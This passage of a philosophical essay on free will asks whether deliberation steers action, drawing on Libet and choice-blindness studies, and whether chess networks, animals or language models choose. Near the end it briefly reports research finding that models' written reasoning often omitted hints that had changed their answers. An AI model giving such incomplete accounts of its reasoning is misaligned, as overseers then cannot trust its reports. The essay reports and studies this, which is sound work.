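This makes it risky for Pereboom to rely on what people find intuitive. He expects people to excuse a manipulated agent just as much when the manipulating machine has no designer, but they excuse the agent less. Still, people can be wrong about what is relevant. The workers faced the same hunger and knew the same facts whether or not their government had a plan, and it's hard to see how a secret plan could make them deserve less blame. Compatibilists who say that a manipulator's intentions matter have to explain why they should, as well as show that people think they do.

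Bypassing gives compatibilists a better justification because it concerns the agent's own capacities. A person can still decide how to respond to a food shortage, but a drug that simply produces a desire to kill leaves less room for his judgment. Diana, however, doesn't bypass any of the adult Ernie's capacities. His own judgment produces his action after thirty years of ordinary experience. Anyone who still thinks he is blameless must have a reason other than bypassing.

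### The Basic Argument

If we take Diana out of the story, it remains true that Ernie never chose the character he began with, and neither did anyone else. Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, has built what he calls the Basic Argument on this fact. Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will* reproduces an encyclopedia article in which he sets it out. Applied to Mara, it runs as follows:

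1. Mara does what she does, in her situation, because of the way she is.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must be ultimately responsible for the way she is, at least in certain mental respects, such as how much she cares about money.
3. To be responsible for that, she must have intentionally given herself the character she now has.
4. She could have done that only if she already had preferences, and therefore an earlier character.
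5. She must also be responsible for that earlier character, which requires a still earlier one, and so on.
6. This series would need a starting point at which she created herself, and there can't be one. So she isn't ultimately responsible for what she does.

Suppose Mara taught herself at twenty to put money first because she admired a rich aunt. We can ask why she admired her aunt. Perhaps Mara's family had been poor. Or perhaps she had decided that wealth was admirable, but then some reason for deciding so must already have appealed to her.

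Strawson's argument doesn't assume determinism. If chance shaped part of Mara's character, that was no more her doing than her genes were. The argument therefore also applies to Kane, who tries to end the same regress with undetermined self-forming actions. Strawson uses *ultimate* responsibility to mean the kind that would make it make sense to say that some people justly go to hell and others to heaven. He also describes it as the kind that would allow reward and punishment to be fair without any practical justification, which is very close to basic desert.

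Strawson knows that his conclusion conflicts strongly with experience. In his example, you arrive at a shop just before it closes, with your last ten-pound note, to buy the one remaining cake, and someone on the steps is collecting for Oxfam. It seems entirely up to you whether to buy the cake or give the money away, even if you accept the Basic Argument. Strawson replies that however fully aware of the choice you are, which reasons finally weigh with you still depends on your mental nature. He concludes that "in the end, luck swallows everything," including the enormous effort some people make to improve themselves, since they were lucky to have a character that disposed them to make it.

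Most compatibilists reject the second step. Wolf had already denied that people must have created themselves to be responsible. McKenna thinks the demand for ultimate origins only restates the incompatibilist view, so it can't be a reason to accept that view. He adds that it's unclear whether the idea of being one's own ultimate creator is coherent, and asks why nothing less should be enough.

However, a condition can be genuine even if no one can meet it. If witchcraft requires a pact with the devil, and there is no devil, then there are no witches. A compatibilist therefore needs some independent reason to think that deserving blame requires less than self-creation, and the best one comes from the excuses we accept. We excuse people because they didn't know, couldn't help it or couldn't understand, but in ordinary life no one accepts "I didn't create my own character" as an excuse. Strawson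 can answer that we'd have to accept it if we thought the matter through, and that Harris's childhood troubles us because it forces us to think it through.

Another reply is that responsibility develops gradually from a self that nobody chose. Mele asks how an ordinary child first becomes morally responsible. He calls someone *directly* responsible for an action if her responsibility for it isn't wholly inherited from her responsibility for other things. If a child can be directly responsible, the regress ends. A four-year-old who hides a wallet behind the sofa may be very slightly to blame, although she did nothing to deserve her love of sweets. Her father's reaction gives her something new to consider next time. By thirty, thousands of her own decisions have helped form her character, and it would be odd to call her merely the product of her genes and her parents.

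Strawson would say that each of these decisions depended on what Mara was already like, so together they never make her ultimately responsible. That seems right, but it matters only if blame requires ultimate responsibility. The gradual account explains how Mara's character can be largely her own work, and why she is more to blame than the child behind the sofa. It doesn't remove the luck, because with different parents she might have grown, by the same gradual process, into someone who returns wallets.

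## Whether deliberation steers what people do

Thousands of Mara's own decisions could have helped form her character only if deciding affected what she did. Nearly every position in the debate assumes that it did. Fischer and Ravizza test the process that leads to an action, Pereboom wants criticism to change what people weigh, and McCarthy attributes Mara's keeping the wallet to her comparison of two results. If her brain had already settled the matter and the comparison were only a commentary, they would all be describing a process that has no effect, and some famous experiments seem to show that this is the case.

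### Libet's clock

Scientists have known since the 1960s that a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain, called the readiness potential, precedes movements that people make at a time they choose. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested whether people are aware of wanting to move when this build-up begins.

Each participant watched a spot of light that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, he or she flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever the urge came, and then reported where the spot had been on first becoming aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, and electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active. The researchers averaged 40 movements at a time, and five students gave them usable data. For movements that nobody had planned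 in advance, the average timings were roughly these:

| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | 550 milliseconds |
| Person first reports wanting to move | 200 milliseconds |
| Person reports moving | 85 milliseconds |

In experiments by Libet and colleagues, the brain seemed to begin preparing to move about a third of a second before the person was aware of wanting to move. The researchers concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act unconsciously.

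The last row shows that people aren't very good at timing their own experiences, since they reported moving before their muscles became active. When the researchers gave them a faint pulse on the hand at random times, they reported it about 50 milliseconds too early on average. But errors of that size can't explain a gap of 350 milliseconds.

It's harder to say what the gap has to do with deliberation. The students were told "to let the urge to act appear on its own", so the experiment excluded the kind of deliberation Mara does about the wallet. If the students deliberated about flicking their wrists, they did so when they agreed to take part. Libet suggested that many actions come from conscious deliberation over much longer periods. He also thought that people could veto a movement after becoming aware of the urge, but a later experiment put the last moment for stopping at about 200 milliseconds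 before the movement, which is when people become aware of the urge.

Brain scanning seemed to widen the gap. Researchers reported in 2008 that they could find some information about a person's coming decision up to ten seconds in advance, but their predictions were only marginally better than guesses, according to Scientific American's *Free Will Is Only an Illusion if You Are, Too*. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, the neuroscientists Aaron Schurger and Uri Maoz and the philosopher Adina Roskies argue that a prediction that is right 60 per cent of the time may pick up only a leaning towards one option. Mara was fond of money before she saw the wallet, and we would expect her brain to show some trace of that.

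Deliberation would still affect what people do even if their actions could be predicted perfectly. A scanner might predict Mara's action by reading the activity in which she weighs the money. If it could predict her action earlier, she would be like Rovelli's chess-playing laptop, which still has to calculate its move although the move is already determined.

### Drift and decision

Libet's argument also assumes that the brain has already decided when the readiness potential begins. Schurger, Hu and colleagues doubt this in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (2021). On their account, activity in the motor areas of the brain drifts up and down at random. If someone has agreed to move soon and has no reason to prefer one moment to another, they move when the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording ends at a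 high point, so the average climbs towards it.

Sea level would produce a similar curve if we recorded it only before waves that came over a harbour wall. On average, the water would rise for some time beforehand, but nothing at the start of the rise would have guaranteed such a wave. If Schurger and colleagues are right, the commitment to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, shortly before the movement and close to the time when people say they decided.

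*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a 2012 follow-up experiment in which Schurger's group interrupted people at unpredictable moments and asked them to move at once. The quickest responses tended to follow a build-up of brain activity that had begun before the interruption. The brain could not have been preparing for a signal it couldn't foresee, so the drift seems just to have been near the threshold for movement already.

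Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, added a comparison that earlier studies lacked. Fifteen people looked at photographs of nature. In some trials they pressed a button when they wanted the next picture, and in others they waited for it to appear. If the early build-up marked a decision to press, a computer should have been able to tell the two kinds of trial apart well in advance. It did little better than chance until about a tenth of a second before the press.

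The accumulating-noise account isn't secure. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* objects that the evidence for random fluctuations is still only indirect. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) connect the signal with what people expect their movement to bring about. But Libet's conclusion requires the signal to mark a commitment to move, not just to come regularly before movement. Jeay-Bizot's result counts against the signal marking such a commitment, even if the noise account is wrong.

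### A thousand dollars for charity

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) showed 18 people pairs of non-profit organisations and asked them to choose one from each pair by pressing a key. In some blocks of trials, the chosen organisation stood to receive $1,000. In others, each would get $500 whichever key the person pressed. The participants had rated the organisations beforehand, so the researchers could compare their choices with their stated preferences.

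| What was at stake | Preference | Average time to choose | Choices that matched earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | clear | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| $1,000 | nearly equal | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
| nothing | clear | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| nothing | nearly equal | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

Maoz and colleagues found the usual readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but none before the consequential ones. They explain this with a version of Schurger's model in which random drift settles choices that don't matter, while a separate process that assesses value settles those that do.

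The missing readiness potential has attracted the most attention, but it's the less secure result. One of the team's analyses was inconclusive about whether the potential was absent or just very weak. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which deliberate actions had a *larger* readiness potential than arbitrary ones. In that paper's own experiment, 49 people chose balloon colours for a party or took the only colour on offer. In both cases, brain activity built up gradually to about the same level before people responded, and more steeply when they responded faster. This suggests that free choices form gradually, much like judgements about what we see.

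The table is better evidence about deliberation. When something was at stake, people took longer if the options were close in value, and they nearly always chose what they had said they valued. When nothing was at stake, neither was true. We'd expect this if comparing the options produced the choice. But the results don't show whether people had to be *conscious* of comparing them, and the value-assessing process in Maoz's model could run without awareness. It would still meet Fischer and Ravizza's test, which concerns whether the process responds to reasons. Someone who thinks responsibility requires conscious control would need further evidence.

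### Defending a choice nobody made

People might compare their options and still have little idea why they chose as they did. In the first experiment on "choice blindness", people looked at pictures of two faces and picked the more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the picture they had picked and asked for their reasons, but in three of 15 trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected picture instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

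This would be awkward for anyone who values answerability. If people readily invent reasons for things they never chose, then when the wallet's owner asks Mara why she kept it, her answer may reveal little about what led her to keep it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They ran a version of the experiment on a computer, then asked participants to pick out the pairs in which they had seen the wrong picture. Across two experiments, participants correctly identified 65.5 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Some had thought they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the mistakes were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils had also widened at the wrong pictures, as pupils do when people are surprised.

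That average combines two very different results. With colour photographs, people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not objected to. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified only 20 of 68. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so people may have noticed some of the other 48 swaps and then forgotten them, but some people probably did accept a choice that wasn't theirs. Grassi and colleagues also found that people objected less often when they had been unsure of their choice.

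Choice blindness therefore seems to be real but narrower than its reputation suggests. Mara, for example, would probably reject a claim that she had handed the wallet in. The effect also concerns what people say after choosing. Someone who can't remember which of two similar faces she preferred may still have preferred that face because she compared the two.

### Planning and habit

Since people's explanations are unreliable, psychologists have looked for signs of planning in what people do. The best-known method is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In some versions, a player, say Mara, chooses between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the red planet 70 per cent of the time and to the green planet 30 per cent of the time, and ship B does the reverse. On each planet she chooses between two aliens, either of which may give her treasure. Each alien's chance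 of giving treasure changes slowly, so she has to keep learning.

Now suppose she takes ship A, lands on the green planet, which is the rare outcome, and gets treasure. If she acts from habit, she repeats whatever was followed by a reward, so she takes ship A again. If she plans, she reasons that the green planet has become more attractive and that ship B is the better way to get there, so she switches. Psychologists call the habitual strategy *model-free* and the planning strategy *model-based*, because only planning uses a model of where the ships go.

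| Last trip | Creature of habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | stays | stays |
| Rare planet, treasure | stays | switches |
| Usual planet, no treasure | switches | switches |
| Rare planet, no treasure | switches | stays |

These are tendencies, since both also take account of earlier trips. Most people fall between the two, so researchers estimate how much weight, *w*, each person gives to planning:

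```
V(ship) = w × V_plan(ship) + (1 − w) × V_habit(ship)
P(A)    = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(A) − V(B))))
```

The first line mixes the two valuations. The second turns the difference between the ships into a probability of choosing ship A, and β is how closely the person's choices follow value. Suppose that everything starts with a value of 0.5, and that the treasure raises whatever gets the credit to 0.7. Habit credits ship A, so it values A at 0.7 and B at 0.5. Planning credits the green planet:

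```
V_plan(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
V_plan(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64
```

If β is 5, someone who relies wholly on habit (*w* = 0) has a 73 per cent chance of taking ship A again, and a pure planner (*w* = 1) has a 40 per cent chance. Switching becomes the likelier choice once *w* exceeds about 0.71. Researchers can learn little about a person from one trip, but each person makes hundreds. They look for the values of *w*, β and the speed of learning that make the person's whole series of choices most probable.

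Daw and colleagues found a mixture of habit and planning. Their participants tended to repeat a choice after a reward, as expected from habit, but less so when the reward had followed a rare transition, as expected from planning. Many later studies have used the task or a variation of it.

Some of those studies have changed how we should interpret the weight. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that planning earns no more reward than habit in the original task, so a low weight may mean only that planning wasn't worth the effort. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changing the task's structure changes what each strategy predicts. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people who received fuller instructions planned almost all the time. They also showed that someone who plans but misunderstands the task can appear to be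 mixing planning with habit. Newer versions of the task give people more help and incentive. In the one used by *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), people know how the ships behave, the usual flight happens 80 per cent of the time, and points convert into a cash bonus.

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* raises a doubt that matters more here. A player could learn the rule "after treasure on the green planet, take ship B" and so behave like a planner without working out where either ship goes, just as McCarthy's lookup table plays tic-tac-toe without comparing moves. Response times offer some independent evidence of planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* explains that someone using a model of the task may slow down after a rare flight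 because it is surprising. Instructions also help, because a person who switches ships soon after being told where they fly has had little chance to learn a rule by practice.

The experiment therefore gives good, though not conclusive, evidence for the part of McCarthy's account that is easiest to doubt, namely that the predicted consequences of an option not yet taken change what people do. When planners switch ships, they pass over the one that brought the treasure because of what the other would probably lead to. The experiment doesn't show how often people do this outside the laboratory, and a woman who has handed in twenty wallets may well act from habit.

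### If the neurons are enough

A philosophical argument would make deliberation idle even if every one of these experiments had come out in its favour. It is known as the exclusion argument, and its best-known proponent was the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to Mara, it runs:

1. The state of her neurons just before she pocketed the wallet was sufficient to make her hand move.
2. Her preference for the money isn't identical to that state, because slightly different firing could have amounted to the same preference.
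3. If one thing is sufficient to cause an event, nothing else causes it too, except in unusual cases such as two assassins whose bullets strike at once.
4. So her preference didn't cause her hand to move.

The argument doesn't depend on determinism or on when people become aware of anything. One reply is to reject the second line and say that her preference simply is a state of her neurons. Kim himself thought mental states could have effects only if we could reduce them to physical ones in a way like this.

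Christian List and Peter Menzies rejected the third line instead. They proposed in 2009 that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and that it has to pass two tests:

1. In relevantly similar situations where the cause is present, the effect occurs.
2. In relevantly similar situations where the cause is absent, the effect doesn't occur.

Mara's preference passes both tests. She keeps the wallet if she prefers the money and hands it in if she prefers the stranger's relief. The exact firing of her neurons passes only the first test, because if one neuron had fired a millisecond later, she would still have preferred the money and kept the wallet. On this account, her preference caused her action and the exact neural state didn't, although that state was sufficient for the action. List (2022), in *Mechanical Choices*, uses agent-level mental causation to answer those who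 conclude from Libet's work that conscious choices are mere by-products of the brain.

Opponents can reply that the tests measure dependence, whereas the exclusion argument is about what produces the action. Consider a kettle with a light that comes on when the water boils. Tea gets made when the light is on and not when it is off, but the light doesn't make the tea, because tea could still be made if the bulb failed while the water boiled. If Mara's preference consists in what her neurons are doing, we can't imagine a similar case in which the preference is missing but her neurons are unchanged. So her preference passes the second test only if we already assume that it couldn't be missing while her brain stayed the same. Someone who thinks that conscious thoughts are a separate by-product, like the light, will deny that. List and Menzies have a good answer to people who accept that thoughts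 consist in brain activity but still worry that only the neurons produce the action. They don't have a good answer to people who deny that thoughts consist in brain activity.

The tests also raise a problem for List's own account of alternatives. In his model of forks at the level of the mind, Mara thinks of the money in two histories, keeps the wallet in one and returns it in the other. If both histories count as relevantly similar, thinking of the money fails the first test, so it didn't cause her to keep the wallet. List can say that her later intention to keep it was the cause, but it may still be a matter of luck which branch she takes, which was the earlier worry. The more firmly her deliberation settles what she does, the fewer alternatives remain open to her afterwards.

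## How simple a chooser can be: chess programs, animals and language models

If choosing is just going through the choice process, then a chess program chooses too, because it goes through the same steps with its legal moves. Nobody blames it for a bad move, and many people would deny that it chooses anything. They object that a theory on which a chess program has free will makes free will too easy to have.

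### Is the account too cheap?

McCarthy wrote that chess programs have free will in his sense, and that greedy John, who picks the larger of two sums of money, may be about as simple as a chooser can be. He disagreed with Dennett's argument that free will depends on complexity, and thought it would be interesting to design the simplest system that has free will. He reasoned that researchers in artificial intelligence study the simplest case of a phenomenon first because they can build only what they understand. People also know that they have options and can talk about them, and McCarthy treated these abilities as additions to the basic process of choosing. He said that anyone who objected on philosophical grounds to calling this process free will could call it "imitation free will".

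List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks a simple chess computer lacks free will. He would credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than any other description. He thinks a chess computer fails this test because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a system with a rule that takes each board position to exactly one next position. In his view a thermostat fails too, while people pass because we can't otherwise explain why they vote or keep promises. He adds that free will may come in degrees, because some agents have richer goals, more options or more control than others.

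The thermostat is a better example for List than the chess computer. A thermostat predicts nothing and follows a situation-action rule, so McCarthy would also say that it doesn't choose. But nobody could write out the chess computer's rule position by position. In practice we'd have to state it as "play the move that scores best", which means comparing moves. List mentions this reply in a footnote. He also allows that a system may have free will if it is too complex for any other kind of explanation to be feasible, and a strong chess engine might well be that complex.

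Other philosophers think the chess program refutes McCarthy. They argue that if it has everything his theory requires and still lacks free will, then free will must require something else, such as open alternatives or consciousness. This is a good objection to the claim that the choice process is enough for responsibility, but McCarthy didn't claim that. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the process is enough for choice, since most people already accept that the dog with two bowls makes a choice.

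### Strong chess without search

McCarthy also conjectured that any successful program for full chess would have to use at least the choice process. A lookup table can handle tic-tac-toe and chess endings with five or fewer pieces, but a table for the whole game would be impossibly large, and every full chess program he knew of looked ahead.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a neural network could play chess without searching through future moves. They took 10 million games people had played online and used Stockfish, an engine that does search, to score the legal moves in each position. They then trained networks on these scores, about 15 billion in total, to predict how good a move is. To play, a network scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score.

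The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memory can't explain this, since almost every new game reaches positions that were not in the training data. But programs that searched while playing were still much stronger. In a tournament among programs, where a lead of 200 rating points means winning about three-quarters of the points, the results were:

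| Program | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-picking network only | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 100% |

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, from a separate rating list for computers.

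Ruoss and colleagues' chess network predicts each legal move's chance of winning and plays the best one, without working out a sequence of moves. If McCarthy meant that a strong program must search through future moves as it plays, he was wrong. But his definition of the choice process doesn't require such a search. He allowed the predicted results to be rough, and a winning chance is a very rough prediction of a result. On a generous reading, then, this network uses the choice process.

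The same team also trained networks to name Stockfish's best move directly, without scoring the others. From the outside, these networks follow a situation-action rule. A small one solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles, against 83.3 per cent for a network that scored every move. The team traced most of the gap to the amount of training data rather than to any advantage of comparing moves, since each position supplies about thirty scores but only one best move.

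### Look-ahead inside the network

Leela's move-picking network also seems to follow a situation-action rule. It takes in a position and produces a probability for every legal move in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens during that pass. The network has 15 layers, and each layer holds a set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

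The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. If the network computes the rook's move in advance, information about it might be stored on the square where the rook will land. To test this, the researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the landing square of White's second move reduced the odds of the right first move, on average by enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Changing most other squares had far less effect. A simple program could also identify White's second move from the activations 92 per cent of the time.

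This shows that the network represents a future move and uses it, but a chooser needs at least two options. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines positions where the network was split about evenly between two good lines of play. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as we'd expect if it were weighing where each line leads. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though they were weak that far ahead. He couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

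In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a later version of the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel. They identified the 100 internal features that most affected each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only about 7 per cent on average, and by less than 2 per cent when the network strongly favoured one move.

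A chooser can compare its options and still not act on the comparison. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles the right move appeared in the middle layers but was replaced in the final ones, usually by a safer, quieter move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in forced checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, and in 97 per cent of cases the network's estimate of who was winning favoured the move it had rejected. When the researchers counteracted the final layers' preference for safety, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

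In those puzzles the network carries out much of the choice process, but a learned preference for safe play determines the move. The network resembles a person who works out that she should do something unusual and then does the usual thing out of habit. This makes it hard to say simply that the network chooses. It may choose in one position and not in the next, and we can't tell from its moves alone when it has chosen.

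On McCarthy's account, whether a system chooses depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour, so its designers may not know whether it does. For example, nobody programmed look-ahead into Leela's network, and it took other people years of research to find it there.

### Apes, rats and frogs

McCarthy doubted that any animal compares consequences, but he believed experiments could settle the matter and proposed one for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a treat off a shelf on that side. The treat hits a baffle, which sends it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, so it can work out where the treat will go.

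With one baffle, the ape might simply learn which way to push for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested a series of six baffles, which can be set in 64 ways. If an ape practised on 32 of these settings and then got the other 32 right without trial and error, he thought we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. The chess networks make this conclusion less certain, since a system can learn to handle new positions without any explicit search. But the networks learned from hundreds of millions of positions, and it would be much harder to explain how an ape could learn to do this without prediction after practising on a few dozen settings.

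A 2013 experiment by Emma Tecwyn, Susannah Thorpe and Jackie Chappell came close to this test. Orangutans and bonobos had to turn paddles in a box so that a reward dropped to an opening. They could do it one step at a time, but did poorly when they had to set the paddles in advance. Apes do better with tools. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans chose a tool that would get them food later, took it away, and brought it back as much as 14 hours afterwards. This suggests that they act with a future use in mind, although some critics think they may just have learned to value tools that had brought them food before.

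The best evidence that an animal represents *several* options comes from rats. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded them while rats paused at a fork in a maze. Cells for places ahead of the rat fired in sequence, tracing a path down one arm and then down the other. Kenneth Kay and colleagues found in 2020 that, as rats approached a fork, the cells' firing could switch between representing one path and the other about eight times a second.

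McCarthy had said he would change his mind about frogs if the part of a frog's brain that responds to the taste of a fly also became active when the frog merely saw one, and if a frog that saw two flies imagined each taste in turn and chose accordingly. He would then accept that the frog had free will in his sense. In 2009, Redish and Matthijs van der Meer found something similar in rats. Neurons that respond to reward also fired at the decision point, before the rat had received anything.

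It's less clear that these previews decide which way the rat goes. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues studied a related phenomenon, where place cells replay whole paths while a rat rests. The replays reflected the rats' past experience and didn't predict their next choice. But rats also pause less at a fork once they know the route well. A rat still learning a maze is a good candidate for a chooser in McCarthy's sense, and its choices seem to give way to habit as ours do.

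### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, produce text by repeatedly calculating the probability of each possible next word or word fragment and picking one, often partly at random. List uses his three conditions for free will to ask whether these and other AI systems could have it.

The first is *intentional agency*, which means pursuing goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. A language model may give different users inconsistent answers, which suggests it has no stable beliefs. List replies that accurate internal representations of the world would help a model predict text, so training might produce them. He cites a study that found representations of places and dates inside language models.

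The second condition is *alternative possibilities*. List thinks that to explain why a self-driving car drove through a junction *rather than* stopping, we have to assume that it had both options, just as we do with voters. These are agential possibilities, so a deterministic program doesn't rule them out.

The third condition is *causal control*, which a system has if its goals and representations explain its actions better than a description of its low-level computations does. List claims only that a system could meet all three conditions, not that any existing system does. He also thinks it doesn't matter that many systems act only when someone prompts them, and compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time.

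The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela makes the stronger claim that current systems already have free will. His *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) discusses agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act. One is Voyager, which sets its own goals and revises its plans while playing the video game Minecraft. Another is Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he thinks we need to assume that such agents have free will to understand and predict them. Martela calls this "functional" rather than "physical" free will. List avoids the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate.

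Predictive success seems too weak a basis for Martela's conclusion. We can also predict a chess program very well by assuming that it wants to win, but that didn't persuade List that it has free will. McCarthy's account depends on whether something inside Voyager represents several options and selects among them. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise defines an agent as a system with an internal architecture capable of agency.

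Researchers have begun to look for this inside language models. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its models wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model had already activated representations of words that could end it, such as "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", so the word it favoured shaped the words leading up to it. This is good evidence of planning in a small task, but it doesn't show that models compare the consequences of actions as Mara does.

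Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning lists options, predicts results and determines the answer, it seems to show the model choosing. Another Anthropic team, led by Yanda Chen, tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent, so the reasoning usually left out something that had changed the answer. Newer models may differ, and a model that gives an incomplete account of its reasons may still have compared its options, just as people who defend a choice they never made may have compared theirs. But the written reasoning doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

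Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't choose because they turn inputs into probabilities, and picking at random from those probabilities is no more a choice than a roll of the dice. He is right about the randomness, and libertarians face the same problem with undetermined choices. But he also argues that a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes what a model does. McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs have identical mappings from positions to moves, but only one of them compares moves. A description of the mapping can therefore leave out whether a program compares its options, which matters to whether it chooses.

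Keshet's argument about responsibility is better. He thinks a responsible agent has to be able to commit itself and to treat its actions as its own. If Mara promises to return the wallet tomorrow, the owner can hold her to it. A chatbot that makes the same promise may keep no record of it once the conversation ends. Memory might fix that, but Keshet would still say the chatbot hasn't really promised anything, because its words get their meaning only from people.

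### Does a chooser have to feel anything?

Tononi and colleagues think that only a conscious being can choose. List disagrees, because he defines free will by what a system can do and thinks a being with no experiences could meet all three of his conditions. Conversely, a being could have experiences and be unable to do anything about them. No step in the choice process refers to experience either, so anyone who thinks choice requires consciousness has to say which step would fail without it. Predicting a fine, or ranking it below 300 euros, does not seem to require feeling anything.

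The case for requiring consciousness is stronger for responsibility than for choice. But Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity could have each of four capacities that a moral agent needs without any subjective experience.

The simplest is *action*. We drive without being aware of every turn of the wheel, and someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular. The next is having *moral concepts*. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions, just as a blind person can't fully grasp "red". Semler answers that a blind person still has the concept of red, and that an agent could know that pain is bad and that people want to avoid it without having felt pain.

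Moral agents must also be *responsive to moral reasons*. Carissa Véliz objects that this requires feeling the pull of those reasons, which a machine can't do. Semler replies that people sometimes make moral decisions with more detachment, and that feelings such as fear can pull us the wrong way. If someone regularly changed her decisions when the moral reasons changed, we wouldn't call her unresponsive because no feelings were involved.

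The hardest capacity is *moral understanding*, which Semler takes to be the ability to explain why something is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. We can understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we don't know what its suffering is like. Véliz answers that we don't need to have felt every kind of pain, but we do need to have felt some. Semler thinks Véliz needs to explain why a little experience of pain should make so much difference, but admits that the argument is partly speculative, because nobody has yet met a being that understands morality without being conscious.

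Semler's argument works well for theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, which require an agent to recognise moral reasons and respond to them. If guilt has to be felt, the argument works less well for P. F. Strawson's theory, which requires a responsible person to be capable of guilt. Semler accepts that it won't persuade people who hold such theories. Basic desert raises a further difficulty. If Mara deserves to suffer a little for keeping the wallet, she can get what she deserves, but a machine that feels nothing can't suffer. It could still be answerable, since it could explain itself, compensate the owner and act differently next time.

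Some people think a machine lacks a stake in the outcome. Yuan's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* reports the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's view that living things act for reasons of their own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar combines signals from its surroundings with information about its own state, such as how hungry it is. If it gets this wrong, it may die, whereas a chess program that loses a game is no worse off.

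But a stake can't replace the choice process, because a bacterium has a stake and, as far as anyone knows, compares nothing. It is also not obvious that choosing requires a stake. Someone who picks a charity for a stranger's money may have nothing to gain or lose, and still chooses. That person does care about something, though, and a defender of Mitchell's view can say that the chess program lacks this concern. Its preference for winning is a score that people programmed it to maximise, and nothing matters to it. That seems a good reason to doubt that we could wrong the program by making it lose, or teach it a lesson by punishing it, but a weaker reason to deny that it selects its moves by comparing them.

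## What ordinary people count as a choice

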